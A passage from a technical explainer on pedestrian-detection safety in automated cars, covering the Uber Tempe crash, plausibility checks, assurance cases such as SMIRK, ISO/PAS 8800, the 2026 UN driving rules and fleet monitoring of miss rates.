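Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software that kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software also contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the positions.

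These alarm times benefit from hindsight, since anyone who knows how a crash happened can write a rule that would have caught it. Distant objects often change from "unknown" to "vehicle" as a car approaches and collects more lidar points. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often each rule raises false alarms on ordinary drives.

### When the car ignores the alarm

Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then suppressed braking for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard, or the person supervising the car was supposed to take over. She received no alert when the suppression began, and she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

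Even without the pause, the car would have braked poorly. The software treated a collision as unavoidable if preventing it required braking at more than 7 m/s², and in that case it did not brake hard to soften the impact. It also let braking increase by at most 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. If the car had started braking at once within these limits, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

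The Volvo's emergency braking system could have acted as an independent check, but Uber had switched it off, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 16 km/h. An alarm 1.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been late but probably still useful if the car had braked immediately.

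After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency, left Volvo's system on and removed the one-second pause. It reported no increase in false emergency braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

### Misses without a contradiction

All these checks detect contradictions, but a missed object does not always produce one. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian from the first frame, her black coat reflects too little laser light for the lidar rule, and her radar echo merges with that of the van. Then no detection disappears between frames, no group of lidar points lacks a matching object, and the sensor outputs do not conflict, so every check passes and the car drives on. Adding more rules would not help. The car would need a sensor that can still detect her, or a speed low enough to stop once one of its existing sensors does.

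Real events can also break the rules. A courier who climbs into a van disappears from the street. A father carrying a child on his shoulders can look like one pedestrian 2.4 metres tall. A detector that classifies electric scooter riders as pedestrians will report pedestrians moving at 5.5 m/s, faster than the rules above allow. If the software discards such reports as impossible, the plausibility check causes a miss. It is safer to treat the class or speed as uncertain and the location as still occupied.

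Rules can also exclude behaviour that is not rare. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The company's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block.

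## Arguing that the whole system is safe

An authority deciding whether to approve the example car needs a reason to believe that its sensors and monitors together make it safe enough. A list of these components and their test results is not sufficient. Manufacturers give the reason in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

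### Claims, strategies, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters". A strategy explains how several smaller claims together support a larger one. Evidence, such as a test report, supports a claim directly. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving. Engineers often draw these parts as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The top claim is at the root, and every branch has to end in evidence, so a reader can spot an unsupported claim.

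The top claim could be that the example car causes at most 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour through missed pedestrians while driving in its ODD. The strategy uses the risk budget to split this into claims about the traffic, the detector and the other layers.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car has at most 10 relevant encounters per hour | Recorded drives in the city | Routes and traffic stay similar |
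| The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 independent encounters without a miss | The testers noticed every miss, and the encounters represent the ODD |
| The other layers prevent a collision after all but one in 100,000 misses | The proof for the lidar checker, tests with deleted detections, track tests | The layers rarely fail for the same reason as the detector |
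| The car slows down or stops when it leaves its ODD | Tests of the ODD monitor | The map is up to date |
| These claims stay true after release | Data from the fleet | The records would reveal a false claim |

Every claim in the table has some evidence, but the third has far too little. If 5% of the detector's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar fail, the tested limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per encounter, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 5,000 times the limit in the top claim. The true rate may be much lower, but the manufacturer cannot show this.

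It is better to find such a gap early, while the design can still change. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) recommends writing the safety case in parallel with development and using it to guide the design. In the example, the manufacturer could limit the car to 30 km/h beside parked vans. The car would then need 9.1 metres to stop, which leaves 1.9 seconds to spare instead of 0.31. Only a miss of more than 38 frames would matter, and the lidar would get about 19 sweeps instead of three. Both claims would become easier to support, although the manufacturer would still have to test them.

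### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence for a perception network falls into four kinds, each with its own limits.

| Kind | Example | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rates | Missed pedestrians in 30,000 test encounters | A limit on the miss rate in conditions like those of the test | Rates far below one in 10,000, or conditions outside the test |
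| Tests for specific insufficiencies | Miss rate after adding noise, blur or artificial rain | That a known weakness is present, or small | That no other weakness exists |
| Design-time controls | Checks that the training data include kneeling people | That developers dealt with a known cause of misses | How much the miss rate fell, unless they measure it |
| Operation-time controls | Share of real misses that the lidar checker catches in time | That some misses do not lead to a collision | Protection from causes that the detector and the control share |

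Only measured failure rates quantify the claim about the detector. Tests under altered conditions, such as artificial rain, help engineers judge where those rates apply. For example, if light artificial rain raises the miss rate from one frame in 200 to one in 10, engineers can infer little about wet streets from a rate measured on dry ones.

Design-time evidence is usually less direct. Developers might plot how large each test pedestrian appears in the image against how well the detector finds that pedestrian. If the detector does poorly on several large, clearly visible people, and most of them are riding bicycles, the developers know to collect more images of cyclists. The plot is good evidence that they looked for weaknesses systematically, but the new data might not remove this one.

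Thomas and Conrad expect careful work on a learned component alone to reach about the level of ordinary quality management, or perhaps the lowest safety integrity level. Most safety-critical uses need more, and the architecture around the component has to provide it. Much of the argument therefore depends on the fourth kind of evidence.

### A complete public case: SMIRK

Manufacturers rarely publish their full safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They believe this is the first complete and fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system.

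When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then uses an autoencoder to reject detections that look unlike the training data, and simple rules to reject implausible ones, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes, the car brakes fully.

The team used AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages:

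1. Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. They turn these into measurable requirements on the component.
3. They specify, collect and check the data.
4. They train the network and test it on internal data.
5. They test it on verification data that had no influence on training.
6. They install the network in the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with its own part of the argument. Together, the stages require 34 documents and data sets, even for a system as restricted as SMIRK. Its ODD is limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case also relies on a driver who can brake if SMIRK misses someone, but the example car has no driver.

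A separate company tested the detector on about 209,000 simulated images. The table shows the results for four of the requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
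| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. However, they wrote the last one as "99% of sequences", which allows exceptions in 1%, and then applied a limit of 3% to the results. Under the original wording, the detector alone fails the third requirement and the version with the cage fails the fourth.

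The safety cage rejected every cone, cube and other shape that might have caused unnecessary braking, as its designers intended, but it also raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, one of the three simulated people in the verification data, a male road worker, accounts for 92% of the additional misses. The people in the training data all wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him as unfamiliar. His miss rate within 50 metres is more than 8%, so the system meets the 7% requirement for the average pedestrian but not for him, even though another requirement is that pedestrians be detected regardless of appearance.

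SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the cage has rejected it, so one wrong rejection could suppress braking for the rest of the approach. This did not happen in the four system tests with the road worker, where the car braked at the first opportunity.

In 25 system tests with pedestrians, SMIRK avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car driving at 58 km/h, which hit her at almost that speed. Full braking at 8 m/s² from that distance would have cut the speed to about 12 km/h. The brakes must therefore have had almost no time to act, yet the results list no delay between the radar's trigger and the braking command. An assessor would want this explained before accepting the safety case.

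The case is still useful, because outsiders can check it closely enough to find such problems. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also report that their industrial partners feared liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A manufacturer could not remove that record, because an authority has to know whether the testers were independent.

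### Four premises under attack

The safety argument for a detector often rests on four premises: the developers have identified all the safety concerns, they have a measure against each one, the measures work, and the remaining risk is acceptable. If all four are true, the detector is safe enough, but each can be disputed.

The first premise is false if it means that developers know every circumstance in which the detector fails. The Bosch list of safety concerns grew from nine to fourteen in four years, and those are only general categories. A better defence is to estimate how much remains unknown. Suppose people sort 30,000 recorded encounters by circumstance, and 60 are the only ones of their kind. Under the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, about 60/30,000 = 0.2% of future encounters will be of a kind that nobody has recorded. The car would meet one about every 50 hours.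 The detector may handle most of them, but if it missed them all, its miss rate would be 20 times the limit of one in 10,000. Developers can defend a weaker premise, that the unknown part is small and other layers protect against it.

A table that assigns a countermeasure to each safety concern does not show that the car is safe, because the countermeasures can interfere with each other. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, reduced false detections but increased misses. To account for such interference, developers can test the system with every countermeasure switched on and report the results for each group of people.

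The hardest question about design-time controls is often whether they work. If developers have added 10,000 images of kneeling people to the training data, for example, they can measure the effect by training the network several times with these images and several times without. If the network misses about 80 of 1,000 kneeling test pedestrians without the images and about 20 with them, the images clearly helped. Such experiments are expensive, and they reveal large effects more easily than small ones.

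The last premise is partly a moral judgement. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk, and a low average can hide a high risk for road workers or children. Human drivers are a possible reference point, but not always a clear one, as Thomas and Conrad show for trains. Simple models assume that a train driver makes one error per 1,000 hours, which would set a fairly strict target for the perception system. Yet Thomas and Conrad also cite research in which train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A manufacturer could choose whichever comparison suits it. One answer is that a public authority should set the limit before the tests, with separate limits for vulnerable groups, and that the manufacturer should then only have to show that the car meets them.

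Doubts about the premises also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four premises, the probability that all are true may be as low as 80%. Thomas and Conrad therefore want safety cases to state and manage their uncertainties explicitly instead of treating each argument as either true or false.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the product to pass, so they may overlook evidence against it. An independent assessor can reduce this bias by looking for reasons each claim might be false. Separate test data also helps, as SMIRK shows. The cage added only 20 misses on the developers' internal test data, so its problem with the road worker became visible only in the independent test.

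### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, addresses such arguments and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use artificial intelligence. It covers hardware faults, systematic errors and output insufficiencies in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It also applies when artificial intelligence is used as a safety mechanism, so a monitor that uses a neural network needs its own evidence.

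The ISO document gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project but does not set a maximum miss rate. According to its introduction, the range of applications is too wide and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The chapter on assurance arguments covers their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the result. Other chapters cover safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation, and an annex gives an example argument.

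A manufacturer cannot prove that its detector is safe by citing ISO/PAS 8800. The document helps an assessor ask the right questions, but the manufacturer has to justify its own limits and evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 also does not cover hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. For that, ISO refers readers to other standards, including ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems that was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification rather than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

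### Approval rules

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". They must also have audited safety processes throughout the system's life, use credible tests, and continuously monitor its performance.

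The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved car in all of them without further checks. The US, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

*New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the UAE's news agency WAM, adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This benchmark is more demanding than an average driver, who may be tired or drunk, but someone still has to turn it into a number. WAM expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027, and his date is probably more reliable because he is responsible for the process.

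Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing binding national standards that build on the UN rules and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) states that the drafting is complete and approval is under way.

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They include an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on vehicles in service. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval in advance. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports are valuable, but they come after the harm and rarely show which claim in the manufacturer's safety argument was false.

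### An indicator that can refute a claim

Simon Burton, then a safety engineer at Bosch, argues in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (University of York, 2018) that developers can never complete a perfect assurance argument before release. They therefore have to monitor performance in the field to find new weaknesses and test the argument's assumptions. For this they need indicators, which are measurements that count against a particular claim when they cross a threshold.

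A fleet can collect evidence on the claim that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. Each car can save a recording whenever the lidar finds an object of roughly human size in or near the lane and the detector reports nothing there for more than six frames. People review the recordings and count the real pedestrians. With 100 cars and 10 encounters per hour for each car, the fleet collects 100,000 encounters in 100 hours of driving per car, or about 12 days at eight hours a day.

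If the true miss rate is exactly at the limit, the expected number of misses in 100,000 encounters is 10. The actual number varies by chance, and for independent encounters it follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k misses) = e⁻¹⁰ · 10ᵏ / k!

The probability of four or fewer misses is 2.9%, and that of 16 or more is 4.9%. This gives the following rule:

| Confirmed misses | Conclusion | Response |
|---|---|---|
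| 0 to 4 | The data support the claim | Continue |
| 5 to 15 | The data do not settle the question | Investigate each miss and collect more data |
| 16 or more | The data contradict the claim | Withdraw the claim and restrict the cars |

Once the manufacturer withdraws the claim, the top claim also loses its support. Until it has new evidence, the manufacturer could limit all cars to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles or stop them from driving in the conditions where the misses happened. It needs to set the threshold and the response before release, because commercial pressure to explain away the sixteenth miss will be strong.

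The threshold of 16 is not especially strict. The count reaches 16 in about 84% of such periods if the true miss rate is twice the limit, but in only 43% if the rate is 50% above the limit. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but would also more often restrict a detector that meets its limit.

This indicator cannot count a pedestrian whom the lidar also misses. If 5% of misses have a shared cause, the fleet fails to record about one miss for every 19 it records, but the fleet data cannot show whether the figure is 5%. The manufacturer therefore also needs people to label a random sample of complete drives, and must trace every collision and near miss back to the claims it contradicts.

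### Drift and new kinds of objects

A claim can become false even if the detector has not changed. If the fleet expands into a district with many bars, relevant encounters may rise from 10 to 25 per hour. The risk per hour then rises by a factor of 2.5, even if the detector misses the same share of people. A gradual change in conditions or data is called drift. The manufacturer can detect it by comparing the fleet's records with the values the safety case assumes, such as the encounter rate or the share of driving at night.

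New kinds of objects are harder to find, but one clue is that the network keeps changing how it classifies an object. Burton describes a network that might rate an object as 83% pedestrian in one frame, and as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next. The fleet can count these changes per 1,000 km, and people can review a sample each week. If small delivery robots appear in the city, the count may rise before any car hits one. A network that confidently classifies every robot as a litter bin would not raise the count, so reviewers should also look at some ordinary recordings.

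### Re-approval after retraining

Suppose the fleet has recorded 16 pedestrians that the network missed, and the developers add these recordings to the training data. The new version detects 14 of the 16 but misses five pedestrians whom the old version detected. The number of misses on the old recordings falls from 16 to seven, which looks like a clear improvement.

Comparing the two versions on the old recordings is misleading. The new version trained on the 16 encounters that the old version missed, so its success there is weak evidence that it is better. If the developers leave those encounters out, the old version has no misses and the new version has five, but this comparison is just as unfair because it excludes every case in which the old version failed. The developers can use old recordings to find new weaknesses, but they need fresh encounters to find out which version is better.

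Developers can collect fresh encounters by running the new version in the fleet without letting it control the cars. The old version keeps driving, with its speed restriction, while the computer records what the new one would have reported. If the new version has at most four confirmed misses in 100,000 fresh encounters, the data support the claim again. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment.

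After retraining the network, the developers have to repeat only the tests that depend on it, including the test of how often the detector and the lidar miss the same person. The brake tests, the proof for the lidar checker and the measured encounter rate still hold. A safety case with clearly separate claims makes it easier to see which evidence is out of date.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a version passes the test by luck. A version whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 2.9% chance of doing so. If the developers test ten such versions, each on fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%. An authority that sees only the successful test cannot take this into account, so the manufacturer should also have to report the versions that failed.
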